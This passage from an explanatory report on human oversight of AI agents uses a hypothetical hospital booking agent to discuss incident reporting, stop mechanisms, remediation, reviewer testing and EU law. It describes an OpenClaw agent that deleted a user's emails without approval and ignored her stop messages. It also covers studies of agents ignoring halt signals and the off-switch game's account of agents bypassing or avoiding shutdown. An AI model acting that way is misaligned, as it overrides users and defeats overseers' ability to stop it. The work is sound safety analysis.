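The figures can't show whether supervision got better or worse, because the study didn't count the agent's mistakes or how many of them users caught. If four turns in 100 contain a serious mistake, a user who interrupts nine of the 100 might catch all four mistakes or none. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

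Some of the change may come from the product itself, because people had to change a setting to stop the approval requests. Anthropic's automated check has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 14, 2026, so the February figures describe the older arrangement. Those figures also come mostly from software work, where a user can run the code to see if it works, whereas a clerk can't test a booking that way.

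The study is still useful for planning. A hospital whose safety case depends on clerks approving every booking should expect some of them to look for a way around the approval step. It should log automatic approvals and interruptions, then have someone read a random sample of the bookings that nobody questioned.

### What incident reports miss

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI across many organisations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined the two best known. The AI Incident Database then had 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had 9,218. Both rely heavily on news articles.

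Six things have to happen before a harm enters such a database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell somebody who will publish it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases got through each step, one harm in 64 would reach the database. A dramatic failure by a well-known chatbot in English has a good chance of getting in. The lapsed ride would probably fail at the second step, because the patient would blame the driver.

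Mengesha and colleagues compared recorded cases of one kind of harm with an estimate of how often it happens. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, only six of them about individual people. Using OpenAI's published figures, the researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. The two numbers measure different things, since a bad reply often leads to no injury. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but even a large error in it would leave a very large gap.

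Other studies describe which people and harms are missing from incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found none that included a child's own account. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

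Laws that require reporting do little to close this gap. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities who receive the reports have no mandate to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and only the most serious events.

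The hospital can remove some of these filters for its own patients by printing the number of a reporting line on every appointment letter and taking reports from patients, relatives and drivers, whether or not they know AI was involved. Reports will probably increase when the line opens, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Reports may also increase because the agent is doing more work, so the analyst should divide the number of reports by the number of bookings. If reports rise from 20 to 30 while the agent's bookings double from 10,000 to 20,000, the rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000. The agent may have become safer per booking, but ten more people have reported a problem, and the hospital still has to find out what happened to each of them.

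## Stopping the system and repairing the damage

When a patient reports a missed ride, somebody at the hypothetical hospital has to decide whether the booking agent should keep running while staff investigate. If they stop it, they need another way to make bookings. Staff then have to undo what they can, find other affected patients, compensate those who lost something, and remove the cause. The hospital should decide how to do this before launch, because nobody will have time to work it out in an emergency.

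### Who may stop the agent, and what happens next

The evidence needed to stop an agent depends on what a needless stop would cost. Suppose clerks can take over for a day at an extra cost of $1,000, and a serious fault would do $20,000 of harm a day. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 5 per cent. A single credible report could be enough, so any nurse or clerk should be able to pause the agent without asking a manager. Restarting it should be harder and require a named manager to first write down what went wrong and what has changed.

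Staff will be more willing to stop the agent if doing so causes little disruption. The hospital could let them block the agent from canceling or moving visits while still allowing it to make new bookings.

The hospital also needs a fallback state, which the system enters when someone stops it. If the agent halts instantly, it might have released a patient's old slot without booking her a new one. The software should therefore finish or reverse the booking in progress, refuse new ones, and give the clerks a list of everything the agent changed that day. At 20,000 bookings a year, the clerks would have to make about 80 each working day. At five minutes each, that is nearly seven hours' work, which one clerk could do if she still knows how to make bookings herself.

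Other systems need different fallbacks. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and Waymo suspended its service. If the nurses' call list fails, the nurses could decide for a few days which patients to call.

### An email agent that went on deleting

Someone with full authority to stop an agent may still be unable to stop it. Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety and alignment at Meta, described such a case on February 23, 2026, and Fortune reported it the same day in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Her agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use a person's email and other accounts. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without her approval.

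Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the conversation and everything it has read. When the text nears that limit, the software has a model summarize it and continues from the summary alone. Yue's instruction to wait was in the conversation, and she said compaction lost it.

The agent's account seems to contradict this. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting her emails.

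An experiment modelled on the case supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of rule in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the rule. When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

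The experiment used one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but stronger models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real programming sessions and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a dropped rule that existed only in the conversation.

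Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores such rules separately and adds them back after each compaction, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them. The hospital should do this and also have its software hold every cancellation until a person approves it.

Yue then tried to stop the agent from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces her screenshot. At 6.00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

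The wording of Yue's messages was probably the problem. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a later code change, shows that the program had recognised the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message. "Stop" alone should have worked, but none of her messages matched. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains that by default other messages sent during a run go to the model as guidance at its next step, so whether the agent stopped depended on the model.

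Models don't reliably obey messages telling them to stop or change course. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested a halt signal that a server sent to agents in the middle of a task. Google's Gemini detected the signal and stopped, but OpenAI's models rarely detected it. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), six strong models often kept working from outdated assumptions after a user changed or withdrew part of a request.

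OpenClaw's next release added Yue's phrases, several others and stop words in more languages, according to OpenClaw (2026). The whole message still has to match a phrase on the list, so "stop deleting my emails" would go to the model. The hospital would do better with a button that cuts off the agent's access to the diary, available on staff phones as well as computers. It should also do a test run to time how long the agent takes to stop after someone presses the button. If the agent makes a change every two seconds and takes three minutes to stop, it will make 90 more changes.

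### The off-switch game

An off switch works only if the agent doesn't bypass it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, an agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action without asking her, drop it, or propose it and let her decide.

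Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to a person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping the action is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent never loses by deferring to a person who judges perfectly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. Her decision gives the agent information about what she wants. If she switches it off, it learns that the action would have been bad for her, so stopping serves the agent's own aims better than acting.

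Real judges make mistakes. If she blocks 10 per cent of good actions and allows 30 per cent of bad ones, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4 − 2.4 = 3.

The agent still gains by asking. But if she allowed 86 per cent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, asking would be worth about −1.5, and the agent would do better to drop the action.

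An agent that is wrongly sure of itself is more dangerous:

| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Drop it | Perfect judge decides | Mistaken judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.85 |

When its estimate is 99 per cent, the agent would still defer to a perfect judge, but it expects to do better by bypassing one who makes mistakes. With this fallible judge, it stops asking once its estimate is above about 93 per cent. If the true probability is only 60 per cent, bypassing the judge gives the person an expected −2, instead of the 3 expected from asking.

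An AI system is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let her switch it off. But an overconfident agent may treat a competent adult the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because it would then be little use.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need to stop a system when its designers have made a mistake, and that the same mistake can remove the system's reason to obey. In his example, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system counts a large loss as a large gain. It continues despite an order to stop, because it calculates that the action is good whatever the person prefers. A hard-coded stop, which the system obeys without weighing it up, solves this version of the problem,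 but the system will, if it can, avoid situations in which the stop works.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge. If the agent has another way to learn what the person wants, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn that way, and then decide for itself.

Uncertainty about the objective is also not enough when the agent is missing a fact. The booking agent could be right that a patient wants to reach her appointment and still not know that her bus has stopped running. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent that knew exactly what a person wanted could do something disastrous if it lacked information the person had.

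Yue's agent may never have weighed whether to obey her, so the game may not explain what it did. The game is more useful as a reason to train agents to treat a person's objection as evidence, but Carey's example is a reason not to rely on that training alone.

### Robodebt

An organisation can also keep a harmful system running after people object. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It was simple automation that followed fixed rules written by people and did not learn from data as modern AI does. The official inquiry called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

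The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. It treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this method assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The scheme was especially likely to misjudge students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

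A hypothetical student earns $26,000 from July to December, then studies on a benefit from January to June and correctly reports zero income for each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $350 a fortnight, or $4,550 in all, even though she owes nothing.

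The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the inquiry. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme's data for the inquiry, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about income averaging in 2017. Numerous tribunal decisions also rejected it, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

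A successful appeal corrects only one debt unless somebody checks who else was affected by the same error. If 1,000 people receive a wrong debt and 50 appeal and win, the other 950 still have the wrong debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also called for better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and for managers to respond.

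Better reporting alone would not have been enough. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Its recommendations therefore include giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and publishing the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

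An appeal also has to pause the harm while someone considers it. barnoldlaw (2022), a law blog, quotes inquiry evidence about a woman with a brain injury whose debt was under review. The agency had recorded that recovery should pause, but she kept getting calls demanding payment. Staff eventually explained that a computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it. The Commission recommended that the agency not start or continue recovery while a debt is in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it.

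The hospital's appointment letters should tell patients that a system made the booking and how to reach a clerk who can change it. If a patient disputes a cancellation, the hospital should hold her slot until the clerk decides. Someone should read the successful objections together each month to look for a common cause.

### Finding and compensating the people affected

Robodebt's victims have waited a long time for compensation. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. The law firm Gordon Legal appealed it in 2024, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This money is in addition to refunds of the debts. Payments that depend on an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

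The agency sent notices to eligible people by post, email, text message or a government inbox. Anyone who didn't register by the deadline gets nothing from the new settlement. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered. Not everyone who received a debt was necessarily eligible, but requiring people to register by a deadline is likely to exclude those who have moved house, are ill, or no longer open letters from the agency that wrongly pursued them.

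The hospital can avoid some of this by using the agent's log to find every patient whose visit the agent moved. It can then check whether a ride lapsed and telephone those patients without waiting for them to complain. If the records show that a patient paid for a taxi, the hospital can refund her without an application. Its contract with the agent's supplier should settle in advance who pays, so that the patient doesn't wait while the two sides argue. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong.

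Compensation could reduce a recipient's benefit if a welfare agency counted it as income. The Australian government is exempting the new Robodebt payments from income testing, tax and debt recovery, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Recipients on benefits still have to report changes in their bank balances, so any compensation they save could affect what they receive.

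### Removing the cause

Staff can repair one case, every case of the same kind, or the cause:

| What they repair | At the hospital | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A clerk books the patient another ride | A tribunal cancels one person's debt |
| The class of cases | Staff find every visit the agent moved and restore the missing rides | The government refunds or cancels all debts based on averaging |
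| The cause | The diary keeps the ride attached when a visit moves | The agency stops raising debts from averaged income alone |

The hospital should first help the patient who is waiting for a ride, but it shouldn't let the agent move patients again until it has dealt with the cause. The cause may be missing data, such as transport bookings the agent can't see, or it may be the agent's objective. If the agent is scored only on how many slots it fills, it will keep moving patients even after the hospital has repaired the link to the transport office.

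A quick patch can move the harm to other people. Suppose the agent moves 1,000 visits a year, 400 of them for patients with hospital rides. Those patients miss 10 per cent of their moved visits because the ride lapses, and the other patients miss 8 per cent for reasons such as a relative who can't change a day off. The hospital forbids the agent to move anyone with a ride, so it makes all 1,000 moves among the other patients. Alternatively, the hospital could repair the diary, after which patients with rides might miss only 2 per cent:

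| Missed visits in a year | Before | After the ban | After repairing the diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with hospital rides | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Other patients | 48 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 88 | 80 | 56 |

A manager who counts only lapsed rides will see them fall from 40 to zero with either repair. But the ban prevents only eight missed visits overall, because 32 more of the other patients now miss theirs. Those patients may not complain to the transport office, since they never had a ride to lose.

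Carey's attempts to repair the off switch have similar problems. If designers give the system a large reward for shutting down, so that it won't avoid the switch, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the system would have expected from continuing, it will avoid the switch whenever doing so offers even a tiny advantage.

Before changing the agent, the hospital should therefore ask whose visits will be moved, delayed or refused instead of those the patch protects. Afterwards it should count every missed visit, whatever the reason, and phone some patients from the groups that had no complaints before the change. It can also try the patch in half of its clinics first, to see whether missed visits rise there compared with the other clinics.

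## Judging whether the oversight works

Suppose a clerk had approved every moved visit whose ride lapsed. Repairing the diary prevents more lapsed rides, but the hospital still doesn't know whether her reviews prevent much other harm. To find out, it can measure what share of bad bookings she catches, how often she overrides a correct one, how long patients wait for her decision, and how much harm occurs with her review compared with none.

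Suppose the agent makes 10,000 bookings and gets 200 of them wrong. The clerk reviews them all, catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct ones:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's errors that remain | 200 | 60 |
| Correct bookings that the clerk spoils | 0 | 98 |
| Total wrong bookings | 200 | 158 |

She catches 140 errors but adds 98 by overriding correct bookings, so the total falls by only 42, or 21 per cent. If she wrongly overrode 1.43 per cent of correct bookings, she would add as many errors as she removed.

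If a wrong booking does $500 of harm and a wrong override $50, as in the earlier examples, she prevents $70,000 of harm and causes $4,900. The reviews cost $20,000 at $2 each. If waiting for her decision also makes 300 patients lose the slot they wanted, at $50 each, that adds $15,000. The net benefit of the review is then $30,100.

The override rate is easier to record, but it can't replace these measures. This clerk overrides 238 bookings. Someone who overrode 238 at random would have the same rate, but would catch only about five errors and spoil 233 correct bookings. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, gives a real example. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure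 doesn't show whether the officers agreed after careful thought or had stopped thinking about the recommendations.

The most direct test is to let a random half of the bookings go through without review and compare the error rates of the two halves. Detecting a fall from 200 to 158 errors per 10,000 takes about 15,600 bookings in each half, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. The hospital would need more than a year and a half to handle that many bookings, but it can measure the catch rate much sooner.

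### Planting errors

The hospital can't calculate the clerk's catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many errors she missed. If a colleague rechecked 400 of the bookings she approved, he would find only two or three mistakes, too few for a reliable estimate. The hospital can instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many she catches.

Suppose she stops 70 of 100. A standard formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

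(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. With p at 0.7 and n at 100, her true catch rate lies between about 60 and 78 per cent. The total of 158 wrong bookings could therefore be anything from 142 to 178. With 400 seeded errors, the range for the catch rate would narrow to between 65 and 74 per cent. If four clerks share the 100 errors and one of them catches 18 of her 25, her range is 52 to 86 per cent, so the hospital shouldn't use the test to rank its clerks.

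The interval accounts only for chance, and unrealistic seeded errors could skew the estimate by more than that. Suppose half of the agent's real errors are visible in the record, and the clerk catches 90 per cent of them. The other half come to light only if she calls the patient, and she catches 10 per cent of those. Her real catch rate is 50 per cent. If 80 of the 100 seeded errors are of the visible kind, which is easier to invent, her catch rate in the test will be 74 per cent. The hospital should copy its seeded errors from real ones, including those it found by telephoning patients, and report each kind separately. The test will still leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered.

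Seeding 100 errors on top of the 200 real ones also raises the share of wrong bookings from 2 to 3 per cent, and a clerk who finds mistakes more often may stay more alert. Her measured catch rate would then overstate the share of errors she catches in a month without seeding.

Airport security uses this effect on purpose. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it to keep people attentive when real threats are rare. But the EDPS gives no detection rates, so its account is better evidence that seeding fictional threats is practical than that it makes screeners more accurate.

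A booking is also harder to fake than an X-ray image, because the screener has the whole image in front of her, while a good clerk may phone the patient. The hospital would need to invent patients with phone numbers that a colleague answers. Otherwise it would be testing only whether the clerk can read a screen.

Seeding is acceptable only if it can't hurt patients. The software has to cancel a seeded booking even when the clerk approves it, and the hospital should test that safeguard before relying on it. Clerks should know that seeding happens, but not when, and managers should agree not to punish anyone for a single miss. Clerks also need a rule to treat every alarm as real until the software identifies it as a test. Otherwise, someone who notices a cancelled cancer treatment might assume it is a test. Seeded errors also take time away from real patients, so the hospital should suspend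 them during a surge.

Using two reviewers avoids the need for fake cases. The EDPS describes a four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks each critical decision, either after the first person or in parallel without seeing the first judgement. Suppose two clerks check the same batch in parallel. One finds 70 errors, the other finds 60, and 42 of these are the same. The first clerk found 42 of the second clerk's 60, so her catch rate is about 70 per cent. That suggests there are about 100 errors in all. The clerks found 88 between them, so both missed about 12. But this estimate is only reliable if they miss errors independently. If neither calls patients, both will miss every lapsed bus service, and the true total will be higher.

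### Who oversees what

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee that anyone removes the cause of the errors, so the framework of Gaube and colleagues includes more people than the clerk. It has a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. A separate oversight layer contains the people who watch over the task layer, along with their own tools and rules. One person can have a role in both layers.

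Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting the two layers. A short version for the hospital's task layer might list the task as booking visits that patients can attend, and the main risks as missed care and wasted journeys. The AI system is the booking agent, which reads the diary but not the transport list. Nurses instruct it within the limits of clinic hours and the transport contract.

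Staff fill in the oversight layer separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Clerk | Analyst | Patient safety officer |
| Purpose | Stop a wrong booking before it affects a patient | Find repeated errors and their causes | Make the hospital and the supplier keep to the law and the contract |
| What they monitor | Each proposed change, next to the transport list | Missed visits, complaints and seeded errors, every month | Logs, complaints and promised repairs, every quarter |
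| How they assess risk and decide | If the patient might miss care, call her | If a rate passes its agreed limit, investigate | If someone has missed a duty, demand a repair |
| How they can intervene | Change the booking or pause the agent | Change the review rules or have the agent repaired | Suspend the agent |
| What they need | Time to make calls | Records from the transport office | Independence from the manager who bought the agent |

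People can also pass problems to each other. For example, a clerk who rejects the same mistake five times should be able to report it to the analyst, who can have the cause fixed.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical and useful for planning, but not whether it reduced harm, so the hospital still needs its seeded errors and comparisons to find that out.

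Gaube and colleagues' framework can help explain the results of those tests. They treat monitoring as a search for signals, which can fail because the information isn't available or because the person doesn't notice it or misinterprets it. Suppose that for 18 of the 30 seeded errors the clerk missed, her screen didn't show the ride. For eight, it showed the gap but she didn't notice it. For the other four, she noticed the gap but assumed that the transport office would book another ride. The hospital should repair the screen first, since training wouldn't help her catch the 18 errors. If she recognised an error but couldn't stop it, the problem would lie in her authority or in the controls.

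### How much a reviewer can change

A reviewer may appear to take part in a decision but have little influence over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements of people and machines by how much the person's answers can change the result. It uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer.

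Here the oracle is a person. Let T be the program, f the function that gives the person's answer to each question, and g the function that T and f together compute, which gives the final output for each case. Then g is Turing-reducible to f, meaning that a program can compute g if it can consult f. If T consults f only once per case and returns the answer as its output, g is many-one reducible to f.

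Some questions are only for show. Chiodo and colleagues count a query as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and they don't count the power to stop the program. This gives three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real queries | In formal terms | With the booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function that doesn't depend on the person | The agent picks 8.30 on Tuesday, and the clerk can only let it go ahead or stop it |
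| Endpoint action | One, at the end | A many-one reduction | The agent finds three appointments and books the one she chooses |
| Involved interaction | Several, possibly without limit | A Turing reduction | The agent asks how the patient travels, searches again, asks if her daughter can come, and so on |

If an agent asks the clerk ten questions but ignores her answers, the monitoring is still trivial. The hospital can check for this by rerunning the same case with different answers to see whether the booking changes.

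The formal categories don't measure how easy a job is for a person. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) options. In theory, that single choice would be an endpoint action, but nobody could read a list that long.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each question shows the person something about what the program is doing and lets her add what she knows. Their argument is theoretical, and they accept that long exchanges can tire people. The professional testers who approved an agent's commands also became less likely to refuse a dangerous one as they handled more requests. Trivial monitoring can be enough when stopping is safe and the danger is easy to recognise. Questions are more useful when the clerk knows, or can find out, something the agent can't.

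The classification matters because legal duties depend on what the person contributes. Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions that machines make alone when these have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that trivial monitoring doesn't take a decision outside this rule, and that current guidance on "meaningful" oversight amounts to requiring an endpoint action. Even an endpoint action may not be enough. They explain that in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a person acted at the end, but the courts in effect treated the arrangement as trivial monitoring.

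They want lawmakers to specify which oversight arrangements count as effective, and they warn of a trade-off. If a clerk and an agent exchange 30 messages before a bad booking, there is a fuller record of how it happened, but it is harder to determine whose contribution caused it. If the clerk only approved the final result, her part is clear, but the agent's reasoning may remain obscure.

### What EU law requires

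Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

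The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A hospital could test each of them:

| What the overseer must be able to do | A test with the clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Ask her which facts the agent can't see |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Check whether she catches seeded errors when the agent seems confident |
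| Interpret the output correctly | Ask her what will happen if she approves a proposed change |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Check that a booking she rejects never reaches a patient |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stop the agent halfway through a move and check that the patient still has a slot |

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

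The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it seems, because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that by focusing on providers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias. They also consider the duty hard to enforce. A provider might point to a warning in the manual, while a clerk approves 200 requests a day because her manager counts them.

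As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why the law classes a system as high-risk:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as in law enforcement and employment | December 2, 2027 |
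| AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date, and further copies of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An older system in a private clinic could therefore remain outside Article 14 as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A booking agent might not count as high-risk, so an EU hospital would have to check.

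The EDPS's guidance gives more practical detail, though it is not law or a legal interpretation. It recommends regular outside audits of both the system and its reviewers, including how much the reviewers rely on the system's outputs and whether they have enough time. The EDPS accepts that organisations may have to review only a sample of decisions, but warns that they will then find some harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may never get a correction. The sample should represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system is unsure. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs. Until these exist, two hospitals that report "effective oversight" can mean different things by it.

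### When oversight excuses a bad system

Some critics think requiring oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate. The public gets a false sense of security, and agencies and suppliers can blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

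The clerk's figures show how this could happen. Her reviews cut wrong bookings from 200 to 158, so the hospital can correctly report that oversight helps. But suppose the clerks used to get only 130 of every 10,000 bookings wrong without the agent. Bookings are then less accurate than before the hospital bought the agent, and nobody will notice if the hospital compares the results only with those of an unsupervised agent. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe, synergy, requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone.

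A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how the overseer can end up with the blame. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing. The software misclassified the pedestrian for about four seconds and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a person's reaction time. The driver was held criminally and civilly liable.

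The driver was partly to blame. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she had been looking down at a television programme on her phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But the investigators also faulted Uber for not making sure she paid attention. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes, and people are poor at watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

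The hospital could treat its clerk in the same way. If it launches the agent knowing that she catches 70 per cent of errors, it has accepted about 60 misses for every 10,000 bookings. When one of those misses hurts a patient, the hospital should ask why the agent made the error and whether another clerk would have caught it, as well as why she didn't stop it. Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos cases as an example of how to divide liability when nobody can trace the cause. In those cases, a court made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there.

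Green proposes moving the main check from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube and colleagues agree that merely appointing overseers can create an illusion of control, so they would give responsibility to people who can change the system as well as to those who check single outputs. The call workers in Allegheny County, whom Green also discusses, are evidence that reviewers can catch serious errors when they have their own information and the freedom to disagree. Green replies that even improved oversight has limits, and one successful case doesn't show that the next agency will meet the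 same conditions.

The legal scholar Johann Laux, as summarised by the EDPS, takes a middle position. He would design oversight on the assumption that overseers make mistakes and have their own interests. Organisations would have to justify the system, rotate overseers, have several people decide together, and limit each body's powers. They would also publish tests of how well the oversight performs, and people could challenge them in court.

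Organisations can weaken all of these arrangements from within. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. In Poland, employment advisers could officially override a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Rotating the advisers would not have changed what those managers wanted. An agency with bad incentives can also write a persuasive justification, which is a good reason for Green's second stage.

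The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an organisation must prove before it starts using a system. Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable for almost any system, because a test with seeded errors needs few resources and can take place before launch. Public approval takes longer, and requiring it is easier to defend for a system that can cut off people's benefits than for one that books clinic visits. Delay also does harm if the system would have helped people. For some uses, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, the EDPS considers oversight the wrong remedy and would reject the system.

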